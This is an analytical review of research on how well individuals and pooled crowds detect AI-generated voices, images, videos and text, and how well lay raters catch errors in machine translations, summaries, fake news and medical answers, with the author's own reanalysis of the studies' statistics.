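The evidence on voices is thin and inconsistent. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners judged a commercial system's voice clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. They were right about whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance, often mistaking AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech generators now imitate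 well.

People lost most of their ability to spot machine-written text much earlier. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it asked people to identify short news articles written by models of different sizes. Average accuracy was about 86% for a deliberately weak model and about 52% for the largest, and it mostly declined as the models grew.

The 2026 news study by Loth and colleagues contained very little human writing, so it is more useful for comparing models. It suggests that even small models have since reached that point. Participants rated each article on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average rating for each of the six models fell near the middle, and models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, did not differ significantly from GPT-4o.

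Loth and colleagues also report fatigue. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 articles and fell after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". This would matter to anyone who employs raters for hours, but the evidence is weak. They report that half the participants judged 12 articles or fewer, so few people can have reached the thirtieth. They also report that 1,054 participants each judged at least five articles, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but they give a total of 2,318. In the same team's other experiment, accuracy at judging origin barely changed over the first 30 items.

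The 30 studies reviewed by Ramos yield 34 estimates of accuracy. Only eight were significantly above 50%: all three for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. The eight include the voice experiment with 60% accuracy, though its researchers concluded that listeners are poorly equipped to spot clones.

The count for text is too pessimistic, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. With 20 raters who average 60%, this method gives a range from about 39% to 78%, so the result counts as no better than chance even if each rater judged a hundred texts. Many of the text studies had 20 raters or fewer. The larger ones had mixed results. In one, 576 Hungarian readers were 66% accurate on stories, while in another, 565 people performed at roughly chance level on social media accounts.

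A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfakes. Shykula and colleagues cite it as showing that human accuracy is near chance, but it is too old to cover the generators in DF26.

### How much of the decline is real?

Accuracy does not fall steadily from the older image and video studies to the newer ones. In the oldest one here, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people already took AI images for real 44% of the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy each group would have on equal numbers of real and AI items.

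| Study and material | AI items flagged | Real items flagged | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing*: images | 56% | 33% | 61% |
| Kamali and colleagues: images of people | 76% | 26% | 75% |
| Pavão: hand-picked images of people | 52% | 44% | 54% |
| Xue and colleagues: everyday video | 62% | 37% | 62% |
| Shykula and colleagues: CelebDF++ video | 75% | 25% | 75% |
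| Shykula and colleagues: DF26 video | 53% | 24% | 64% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*: video | 60% | 23% | 66% |
| *Reality Perception Gap*: video | 45% | 33% | 56% |

People scored 61% on images in 2023 and 75% in 2024, though generators surely didn't get worse in between. *Human vs. AI* (2024) mentions another early image test with an average of 49%. The choice of images, participants and instructions can change the result more than a year or two of technical progress does, so comparisons within one study, like those by Das and by Shykula and colleagues, deserve more weight than comparisons across studies.

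Hand-picking is one obvious explanation. To measure its effect, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of their chosen AI images and generated at least 11 more from each prompt, this time without selecting among them. The hand-picked images were more convincing than 84% of the new ones. When only 30% to 50% of visitors had recognised an original as AI-generated, visitors recognised the new versions 31 percentage points more often on average. The median participant in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* scored 60%, but those images were also selected. The author had discarded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and acknowledges that plenty of AI images still have such errors.

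But hand-picking doesn't easily explain the drop in detection between Kamali's experiment and Pavão's, because both used hand-picked images. Kamali's visitors in 2024 correctly identified roughly 76% of portraits from Midjourney versions 5 and 6, while Pavão's users caught 52% of the images from version 7. Selection made Kamali's Midjourney images only about 8 points harder to spot, so Pavão would have had to be far more selective to produce a 24-point gap. Some of the gap may come from differences in the photographs or the participants, though, since Pavão's users also flagged more real pictures as fake.

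Hand-picked fakes are a fair test for moderators, because someone who wants to deceive people will choose the best of several attempts. They are a less fair test for a company that asks lay raters to judge everything a model produces, since those raters will also see the bad attempts.

Scores also depend on the task. DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren’t Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows* reports that 4,016 US consumers were right 71.6% of the time when they saw a real image and an AI image side by side and had to say which was which. That is easier than judging one image alone, because a viewer only has to decide which of the two looks more suspicious. Under the standard model of such judgments, 71.6% on pairs corresponds to about 66% on single images, which is not far from Microsoft's 62%.

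In experiments, a habit of answering "real" matters less than one might expect. Xue's viewers did not lean significantly either way, and Kamali's visitors at first called 63% of images fake but soon stopped doing so. In DF26 the students did lean towards "real". Under the same standard model, without this lean they would have caught about 65% of the fakes instead of 53%, but also flagged about 35% of real clips instead of 24%, so their overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

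The habit probably matters more outside experiments, where nobody announces that some of the items are fake. In one small study in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. They were right 85% of the time when the researchers warned them beforehand and 52% of the time without the warning. Nearly all the figures in this literature come from people who knew what to look for, so those figures are closer to an upper limit on what people notice while scrolling through a feed.

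Some of the decline remains after all this. In DF26, the viewers, instructions, clip length and treatment of real footage stayed the same, and the fakes still became harder to catch. But the kind of fake changed along with the generation of technology. CelebDF++ includes face swaps that the students caught only 42% to 50% of the time and animated faces they caught more than 90% of the time. A collection with more of those face swaps would have made the decline look smaller.

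Newer generators are sometimes easier to spot than older ones. The students caught 75% of the clips from Wan 2.6, released in December 2025, but only 34% to 52% of those from its predecessor, Wan 2.2, depending on whether it started from an image or from text. Popular generators can be easy to spot too. Artificial Analysis rates video models by asking people to choose between their outputs, and Grok Imagine 1.0, the highest rated of the seven, was also the easiest to identify, at 76.5%. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating, and the students caught fewer than half of its clips. The exact order is uncertain because there were only about 100 to 130 judgments for each model and setting, but people can evidently like a video that doesn't look real.

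Visible cues are disappearing, but unevenly. People can still recognise the output of some generators but consistently take that of others for real, and an average hides this difference. In one image experiment in Ramos's review, 104 adults recognised 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev. The lower figure is worrying for a crowd that decides by majority, because most individual judgements of those images were wrong.

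### Do people know how well they do?

Surveys suggest that people overrate their ability to spot AI-generated content. In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat confident that they could do so. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, from the market research firm Conjointly, found that the share of confident respondents rose from 31% in June 2023 to 42% in October 2024, while fewer people got at least 70% of the images right.

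People seem to be similarly overconfident about faces. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes a test from which the researchers had removed images with obvious flaws. People with ordinary face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance but were still confident in their answers. The university attributes much of this confidence to cues that worked on early AI faces.

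When asked for a number before watching any videos, however, Xue's participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which matched their actual score. Their average confidence while judging was 64%. But they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to others. This suggests that many people know the task is difficult but think it is even more difficult for everyone else.

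Xue and colleagues argue that individual errors were large even though the average prediction was accurate. The weakest quarter of participants predicted they would get 59% right but got 45%, while the strongest quarter predicted 64% and got 82%. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least able people to overestimate themselves most.

Luck could produce much of the same pattern. If everyone had the same 62.5% chance of being right on each video, scores over only 18 videos would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 14. By that estimate, chance accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in scores, and many people in the bottom quarter were unlucky. After a rough correction for luck, the bottom quarter's real ability is about 57%, close to the 59% they predicted, and the top quarter's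 is about 68%.

Vague questions may therefore make people seem more overconfident than they are. A person who expects to be right 62% of the time could honestly tell a pollster that they are "somewhat confident". But Xue also found that the most overconfident people were more inclined to call a video human-made, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on lay raters.

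## Does pooling many judgments recover what individuals miss?

Individual viewers still notice many fake videos. Two studies from 2026 tested whether crowds do better and got nearly opposite results. In one, pooling about six opinions per video raised accuracy from roughly 75% to 90%. In the other, a majority vote of ten raters missed more fakes than a single rater did.

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) reported the more encouraging study in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. They paid 200 people on Prolific $10 each for about an hour's work. Half watched clips from DF40, an existing collection in which software has swapped or animated the faces of people in YouTube videos. The other half watched home recordings of people drinking coffee or walking around a room, mixed with copies that showed somebody else's face. The researchers made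 these copies with a publicly available program that requires no coding. Each collection had 1,000 clips of around 30 seconds, half of them fake. Participants rated 60 clips each on a five-point scale from "Definitely a Deepfake" to "Definitely Authentic", so each clip received about six ratings.

Individuals were right 74% of the time on DF40 and 78% on the home videos. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each clip, giving more weight to people who had judged other clips well. This pooled verdict was right 89% of the time on DF40 and 93% on the home videos, although the 93% seems to cover only the 779 home videos in which software could find a face.

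Soprano and colleagues, who took a simple vote among ten workers per clip, got less encouraging results. They used two collections, the harder AV-Deepfake1M and the easier Trusted Media Challenge (TMC).

| Study and material | Misses, one rater | Misses, pooled | False alarms, one rater | False alarms, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postiglione and colleagues: DF40 | 19% | 13% | 32% | 9% |
| Postiglione and colleagues: home videos | 21% | 9% | 22% | 5% |
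| Soprano and colleagues: AV-Deepfake1M | 54.7% | 72.2% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| Soprano and colleagues: TMC | 36.7% | 44.4% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

The top two rows are estimates based on the accuracy and F1 score that Postiglione and colleagues report. The F1 score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right. The 8.3% in the bottom rows is one clip out of 12, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 38%.

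Pooling reduced false alarms in all four cases. It reduced misses only in the study by Postiglione and colleagues.

### Why the majority missed more than its members

On AV-Deepfake1M, an average of 45% of workers flagged each fake. A fake needed six flags out of ten to be caught, because a five-to-five tie counted as authentic. If workers judged independently and each had the same 45% chance of flagging any fake, 27% of fakes would get six or more flags and 24% would tie. The crowd would therefore miss 73% of the fakes, which is almost exactly the share it did miss.

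The tie rule accounts for much of the crowd's high miss rate. If ties had counted as "manipulated", the same calculation would give a miss rate of about 50%, slightly lower than a single worker's. Some authentic clips would also have tied and been wrongly flagged, but not many, since on average only 22.5% of workers flagged an authentic clip.

The TMC result needs a different explanation. An average of 63% of workers flagged each TMC fake, so voting should have helped. If all the fakes had been equally hard, the majority would have missed about 29% of them, but it missed 44%. The fakes must have varied widely in difficulty, like the mixed sets for which Condorcet's theorem fails. Workers caught 77% of the fakes with only the picture altered and 72% of those with only the sound altered. They caught 42% of those with both altered, and a majority vote lowers a rate like that further.

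Agreement between workers supports this account. Two workers who judged the same AV-Deepfake1M clip gave the same answer 57.5% of the time, close to the 54% expected if difficulty did not vary among the fakes or among the authentic clips. On TMC they agreed 67.7% of the time, compared with an expected 56%. So TMC had more clips that nearly everyone got right and more that nearly everyone got wrong.

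Fakes with both sound and picture altered were the hardest to catch in both collections. One possible reason is that people notice a mismatch between the voice and the lips, which may disappear when software alters both. When workers flagged a TMC clip with only the sound altered, 72% of them blamed the picture alone and only 1% correctly blamed the sound alone, so they noticed a problem but rarely identified it. If people do rely on this mismatch, crowds would find it harder to catch fakes from a generator that produces matching sound and picture.

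### Could a different rule have caught them?

The workers flagged AV-Deepfake1M fakes twice as often as authentic clips, so a threshold between the two rates, such as four flags out of ten, should work better than a majority vote. If the clips were equally hard and the workers judged independently, that rule would catch 74% of the fakes and wrongly flag 17% of the authentic clips, which is better than a single worker does on both counts.

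Real clips vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller than this. But the estimate suggests that some workers had noticed many of the fakes that the crowd's combined verdict missed. Soprano and colleagues have published the individual votes, so other researchers can count how many clips received four or five flags. They also suggest further review of clips on which workers disagree, which would work in much the same way.

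They tested another remedy, giving reliable workers more influence. They estimated each worker's reliability from that person's other answers, then combined the votes using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that treats part of each vote as uncertain. A less reliable worker's vote is treated as more uncertain, so it has less effect. However, each worker had judged only four clips, so each estimate rested on three answers.

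This caught three more of the 36 fakes in AV-Deepfake1M and four more in TMC, lowering the miss rates to 63.9% and 33.3%. It also wrongly flagged two more of the 12 authentic clips in AV-Deepfake1M and one more in TMC, raising the false alarm rates to 25% and 16.7%. The difference from majority voting was not statistically significant in either collection.

Whether catching more fakes is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common fakes are. The trade looks good in these collections, where fakes outnumber authentic clips three to one. On a platform where one video in a hundred is fake, the AV-Deepfake1M rates would result in about one more fake caught and 165 more false alarms per thousand videos.

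### Why do the two studies disagree?

The mix of fake and authentic clips explains little of why pooling helped less in Soprano's study than in Postiglione and colleagues', where it added 14 or 15 points. On an even mix, Soprano's individual workers would have been right 61% of the time on AV-Deepfake1M and the majority vote 60%. On TMC, the figures would have been 70% and 74%. The share of fakes also had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, which reports five experiments with 2,215 participants.

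Clip length may matter more. The typical clip lasted 7 seconds in AV-Deepfake1M and 56 seconds in TMC, so workers had more time to notice a flaw in TMC. But the collections also differ in how the fakes were made, and nobody tested the effect of length on its own. The TMC crowd also did worse than Postiglione's, even though the TMC clips were nearly twice as long.

Muted speakers could have caused some of the misses. Two thirds of Soprano's fakes had altered sound, and the instructions did not tell workers to turn their sound on before the first clip. But muting can't be the main problem, because workers missed 45% of the AV-Deepfake1M fakes with only the sound altered, compared with 58% of those with only the picture altered.

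Averaging people's ratings was more accurate than taking a majority vote. When Postiglione and colleagues reduced each five-point rating to a vote and took the majority, accuracy was 82% on DF40 and 90% on the home videos. A plain average of the ratings scored 88% and 93%. Giving more weight to accurate people then added less than one point on DF40 and nothing on the home videos. So most of the advantage over voting came from letting people express doubt. Participants were noticeably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and reducing ratings to votes discards that information.

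However, the plain majority also beat individuals by 8 points on DF40 and 11 on the home videos, so the scale is only part of the explanation. The datasets probably also differ in how many clips fooled most viewers. Accuracy on DF40 clips averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points across clips. With only six ratings per clip, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 18 points. After a rough correction for chance, perhaps one DF40 clip in fifteen would fool most viewers, and only about one home video in a hundred. In AV-Deepfake1M, viewers judged the median clip correctly only 50% of the time.

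Postiglione reports that pooling cut "catastrophic failures", meaning scores more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, from 19% to 1.9% on DF40 and from 17% to 1% on the home videos. These drops overstate the benefit of pooling. On a five-point scale, every individual answer on the wrong side of "Unsure" is at least 0.75 away from the truth, so even a hesitant "Likely Authentic" for a fake counts as catastrophic, while an average can be that far off only if nearly everyone is wrong. Under plain majority voting, where every verdict is all or nothing, the failure rate on DF40 was 18%, hardly better than the 19% for individuals. The averaged score is still useful, because moderators could act on scores near 0 or 1 with some confidence and look more closely at those in the middle.

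Postiglione and colleagues also combined people with 95 automated detectors. On DF40, the detectors were right 61% of the time individually and 87% when pooled. On the home videos, they were right only 54% of the time individually and 61% when pooled. Adding the detectors to the human crowd raised its accuracy on DF40 from 89% to 94%, but did not help on the home videos.

The researchers stress that people and detectors never failed catastrophically on the same clip, but the rarity of such failures weakens this evidence. On DF40, the human crowd failed this way on 19 clips and the detectors on one, so an overlap would have been unlikely even if the failures were unrelated. The direction of the errors is more informative. Most of the human crowd's failures were fakes that it judged real, while all eight of the detectors' failures across the two collections were real clips that they judged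 fake.

### What more than a hundred judges per video could do

Six or ten raters is a small crowd. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) had earlier collected judgments from 15,016 people across two online studies. Participants judged ten-second clips of unknown actors from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for automated detectors that ended in 2020.

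In one of the studies, participants saw one clip at a time and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. The 304 people recruited through Prolific were right 66% of the time and caught 57% of the fakes. Averaging their answers for each clip raised accuracy to 76%.

That crowd gave more than a hundred judgments per clip on average. If every clip had been equally hard and people had erred independently, the majority vote of a hundred people who are each right 66% of the time would almost never be wrong. But the actual crowd got about a quarter of the clips wrong. Recruiting more people would have changed little, because most viewers misjudged those clips.

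People did much better in the other study, which showed a fake beside the original video and asked which was which. A majority vote of the participants would have been right on 53 of the 56 pairs. The two studies used different clips, so the comparison is inexact. Still, a trustworthy original to compare against may help a crowd more than extra members do, although moderators rarely have one.

Groh and colleagues also compared a crowd with the detector that had won the contest. On the same 50 clips, the detector was right on 40 (80%) and the crowd on about 38. The detector was right on only 65% of the contest's full test set of 4,000 clips, so the 50 clips happened to be easier for it.

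In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), participants judged clips, then saw a detector's estimate and could change their answers. This raised individual accuracy from 66% to 73%, but the detector alone scored 80% on the same clips. The paper compares the 73% with the detector's 65% on the full test set, which makes people with the detector's help look more accurate than either alone.

Groh and colleagues report that people and the detector together outperformed either alone, but these figures are consistent with that only for the pooled judgments. They also found that wrong estimates from the detector often made participants less accurate. For example, the detector gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake. If a whole crowd sees such an estimate, the detector's error becomes a shared one.

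The participants in *Diverse Misinformation* did not know to look for fakes, and they were right only 51% of the time. A platform that waits for ordinary viewers to report suspicious videos may therefore have much less information to pool than these experiments suggest.

Pooling worked very well on older synthetic speech. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) had 529 people listen to English or Mandarin recordings, and those who judged one clip at a time were right 70% of the time. Given a random pair of one fake and one genuine clip, an individual's suspicion score was higher for the fake about 74% of the time. Averaging scores across listeners raised this to about 95%.

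Hearing five examples of fake speech beforehand helped individuals slightly but made no difference to the crowd. The 95% measures how well the crowd ranked the clips, so a moderator would still have to choose the score at which to flag a clip. Mai and colleagues say their speech generator was not state of the art.

### Faces, where the plain average can fail

Pooling judgments cannot help if individuals have no useful information about an image. In *Is this real?*, people performed at chance on still images of faces but beat an automated detector on videos, perhaps because movement reveals flaws that a still picture does not.

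The results for crowds are mixed. In *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, Kramer and Cartledge (2024) had people take the same test twice, rating faces on a seven-point scale. Averaging different people's ratings improved detection, while averaging one person's two ratings helped little. This suggests that each person's mistakes were fairly stable but differed from other people's, which is when a crowd is useful.

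PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* describes a study that simulated crowds by combining the answers of eight people. This significantly improved the accuracy of "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good with faces, but did not improve the accuracy of ordinary participants. The ordinary participants often assumed that older-looking faces were real, which would be a shared error.

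Hegeman and Trueblood's plain average, too, failed until they corrected each person's answers. They made the corrections with logistic regression, a standard way of turning a score into a probability. For example, if 65% of the faces that a participant called "80% likely to be human" turned out to be AI-made, the correction would treat that answer from that person as mild evidence of AI.

Weighting workers by reliability cannot do this. Soprano and colleagues gave no weight to workers who did worse than chance, so their method ignored people who were consistently wrong.

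### Does talking work better than voting?

A vote gives the one person who spotted a real flaw no more weight than anyone else, but in a discussion that person can point it out to the others. Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, tested this with 50 three-paragraph news articles. They replaced one paragraph in each article with text from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and asked people to identify that paragraph. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

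Lay workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk were right 45% of the time on their own. A second group, who could see the first group's answers, were right 51% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Eighteen people with expertise in English were right 56% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they met on Zoom in groups of three.

The experts gained twice as much, but they talked live, while the lay workers only saw other people's choices. The experiment can't show whether lay raters would benefit from live discussion. The experts' meetings also lasted one and a half to three hours and covered the same 50 articles they had already judged alone, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the articles again.

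Voting might have produced much of the same gain. If three experts are each right 56% of the time, err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the two wrong paragraphs, their most popular choice is right about 65% of the time, with ties broken at random. That is four points below what the groups achieved by talking, and with only six groups, a gap that size is not much evidence that discussion works better than voting.

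Still, the conversations seem to have helped people notice specific flaws. When the experts were right, they cited poor coherence 32% of the time in groups and 21% alone, and lapses of common sense 28% of the time in groups and 13% alone. One person can point out such flaws and another can check them. But current language models make these mistakes much less often than GPT-2 did. If a paragraph contains no visible flaw, group members can only exchange impressions, and a confident but mistaken member may persuade the rest.

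### What can these crowds tell us about the next generator?

All of these experiments used existing material, much of it already old when people judged it. How well a crowd does against a future generator will depend mainly on how many of its fakes most people can still recognise. If ten people rate each item independently and six must flag a fake to catch it, the group catches 92% of the fakes that 75% of raters notice. That falls to 63% for fakes that 60% of raters notice, 26% for those that 45% notice, and 5% for those that 30% notice.

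Postiglione and colleagues mostly tested face swaps and animated faces, and they caution that future generators may pose different challenges. Their home videos include fakes from five face-swapping models, among them an older, lower-quality one and the program's highest-quality option. The headline figures average over all five, but comparing the crowd's results on each would give a rough idea of how quickly the benefit of pooling fades as fakes improve.

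Soprano's study comes closer to a comparison over time because the researchers used the same procedure on collections from 2022 and 2024. The crowd did much worse on the newer collection, but its clips were also far shorter, so we cannot attribute the difference to better technology alone.

The experiment by Groh and colleagues is weak evidence about current generators, since its fakes date from 2020 or earlier. It is better evidence about the effect of crowd size. Even with more than a hundred judgments for each clip, pooling did not catch fakes that most of the crowd took for real.

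Hegeman and Trueblood fitted and tested their corrections on AI faces from a single generator, StyleGAN2. If people did not misjudge a new generator's faces in the same way, a correction that reverses their answers could make the crowd less accurate.

Requiring fewer viewers to flag a clip would help with some newer fakes but not with the best ones. For example, students in the DF26 experiment flagged LTX 2.3 clips about as often as real footage. A majority of ten such viewers would catch about 2% of those clips. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would flag real footage at almost the same rate.

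## Can lay raters catch errors in content rather than signs of a machine?

Readers can check a false sentence against what they know, however smoothly it reads, whereas they can't tell a generated video from real footage if the two look exactly alike. The best evidence that lay crowds can do this kind of checking comes from news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested whether small groups of lay people could substitute for professional fact-checkers.

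Facebook gave the researchers links to articles that its software had picked because they were widely shared, looked likely to be misleading, or dealt with civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of these articles. 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's name. The researchers averaged the ratings of crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so a crowd of ten cost roughly 90 cents per article.

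All three fact-checkers chose the same label for only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Eight lay raters who saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and with 22 raters the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the professionals.

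The comparison favours the crowd somewhat, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings reduces the effect of individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than any one of them. By a rough calculation, the crowd of 22 would have a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the 0.62 between two fact-checkers. That is still impressive, given that the crowd read only a few lines and looked nothing up.

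A crowd of 26 raters who saw the publisher's name scored a random true article above a random untrue one 86% of the time. The rate was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% for the rest. This accuracy came mostly from pooling the ratings, since individual participants often misjudged headlines. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the wider research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and were similarly optimistic.

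### How far does the news result carry?

The crowd could judge the headlines without research partly because most of them were implausible. In an example from Allen and colleagues, almost anyone can reject "the earth is a cube", but few people know whether the Pacific is at most 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep. The errors in a good chatbot's answer are probably more like a wrong figure for the Pacific's depth.

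The articles were at least harder than the headlines researchers usually choose. The crowd did substantially better when the team applied the same method to an older, hand-picked set. But the team could not inspect how Facebook had selected the articles, and acknowledges that the company might have supplied easy ones.

They also dropped 299 of Facebook's 796 links because the headline and opening lines contained no factual claim, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a crowd would find one false sentence in the middle of a long answer. The publisher's name helped the crowd slightly, but a chatbot's answers have no such clue, because the same system writes both good and bad ones.

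### Translations that became too good for the crowd

As machine translation improves, crowd workers may rate it more generously than professionals do. In 2018, a research team claimed that its system translated Chinese news as well as people did, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) challenged this claim by repeating the evaluation with professional translators and bilingual non-experts. It also cites a project in 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

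Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made a more careful comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using human and machine translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A separate group of professionals marked and classified each error. A major error normally took five points off a translation's score, and a minor error took off one.

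| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German: human | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.9 |
| English to German: best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.0 |
| English to German: weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 3.0 |
| Chinese to English: human | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.4 |
| Chinese to English: best machine | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.0 |
| Chinese to English: weakest machine | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.9 |

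The crowd still gave the weakest machine the lowest score in both languages, but it scored the best machine and a human translator almost the same. For German, the gap between those two was 0.09 points for the crowd and 0.95 for the professionals. Random disagreement among workers would make the ranking less reliable without shrinking the average gap, so either the workers overlooked the errors or many of them rated carelessly.

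WMT's own crowd workers had done even worse on Chinese, ranking a human translation last of nine. However, they compared each translation with another English version rather than the Chinese original, so they may have penalised wording just for being different. That makes the 0-to-6 scores a fairer test.

The types of error help explain the result. About 80% of the major errors in Freitag and colleagues' data were errors of accuracy, such as a mistranslated phrase, and only about 6% were errors of fluency. A sentence with the wrong meaning can still read well, so a rater has to compare it with the original to find the error. The researchers also suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. The crowd ranked a deliberately free human translation below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system.

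In the experiment, professionals both scored sentences and marked errors, but crowd workers only gave scores. They might have noticed more errors if they had been asked to mark each one.

WMT has since moved to professionals who mark errors. Monz, Murray and colleagues (2024) report that the 2024 competition introduced Error Span Annotation, in which annotators highlight each error and then give an overall score. Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the organisers used professionals again in 2025. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls these error-marking methods the de facto gold standards at WMT.

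Human evaluation is expensive. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that 36 teams entered, but the budget typically covered human evaluation of only about 18 systems per language pair. Software ranked the others. Automatic scoring already rivaled the crowd by 2021, when Freitag's team found that many automatic measures agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own human scores did.

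### Summaries on which raters agree, but not with experts

The split between crowd and experts is even wider in SummEval, a collection released in 2021 in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (whether its facts matched the article). There was almost no correlation between the two groups' scores.

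In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed the ratings using Qwen2.5 models of six sizes as AI judges. The judges' correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, with a few dips along the way. Their correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size. The experts' own scores predicted the crowd's no better, so a weak AI judge does not explain the low correlation.

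One worker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. This agreement also means that hiring more of them would hardly have helped. By the standard correction for noisy averages, even an unlimited crowd of such workers would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the experts. A company that checked only whether its raters agreed with each other would have found nothing wrong with these labels.

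Ranking the 16 systems by the crowd's scores, though, would have produced a more or less arbitrary order. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce.

It is unclear what the workers were agreeing about. Narayanan suggests that they responded to features shared by all the summaries of an article, and which article was summarized did explain 11% to 16% of the variation in their scores, compared with 6% expected by chance. But most of their agreement remains unexplained, and summary length doesn't account for it. A clerical error that attached scores to the wrong summaries in the original data could produce much the same pattern. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published levels of agreement among raters, but such an error would not change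 those levels.

So the reanalysis doesn't show that lay people can't judge summaries. The two groups also worked differently. The experts rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, which raised a standard measure of their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers rated once, alone. Narayanan has not identified the cause of the split and warns against taking it as evidence that crowd work is poor. It is safer to conclude that ratings can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

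### True and false news written by machines

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth and colleagues found that people judged truth better than AI origin. On machine-written fake news, participants were right about truth 75% of the time but about origin only 59% of the time.

People who took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about truth 74% of the time, compared with 67% for faster judgments. They also judged origin more accurately, at 56% compared with 48%. People chose their own pace, so more careful participants may account for some of the difference. The origin figures are only approximate, since the study's overall figure of 58% is higher than both. People who said they were more familiar with fake news tended to be more suspicious but were hardly any more accurate.

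The researchers did not pool these judgments. If every item were equally hard and raters erred independently, a majority vote of 11 raters would catch about 97% of the machine-written fakes. It would also correctly pass about 87% of the truthful machine-written items, which individuals judged correctly 66% of the time. Real items vary in difficulty, so an actual crowd would do worse. Still, individuals were right more than half the time on both kinds of item, which was often not the case for recent AI video. However, the text came from models no newer than GPT-4o, and some of the fake stories may have been recognisably false to anyone who follows the news.

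### Medical advice

Medical answers are a harder test because most readers lack the knowledge to check them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from a health website. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer. About 100 lay people then each judged ten answers drawn at random from 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate AI answers and 30 answers written by doctors.

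Lay raters called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, but also 87% of the inaccurate ones and only 81% of the doctors' answers. Combining the judgments of many raters would not fix this. If only 13% of raters reject an answer, a majority of 11 independent raters will almost never reject it, and requiring few enough rejections to catch it would also mean rejecting many of the doctors' answers.

Readers found the AI answers easier to understand, which may explain some of their approval. The doctors' replies were often abrupt or badly typed. One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix a case of air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained why. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which sounds cautious and reasonable to someone who doesn't know that the operation treats a different condition.

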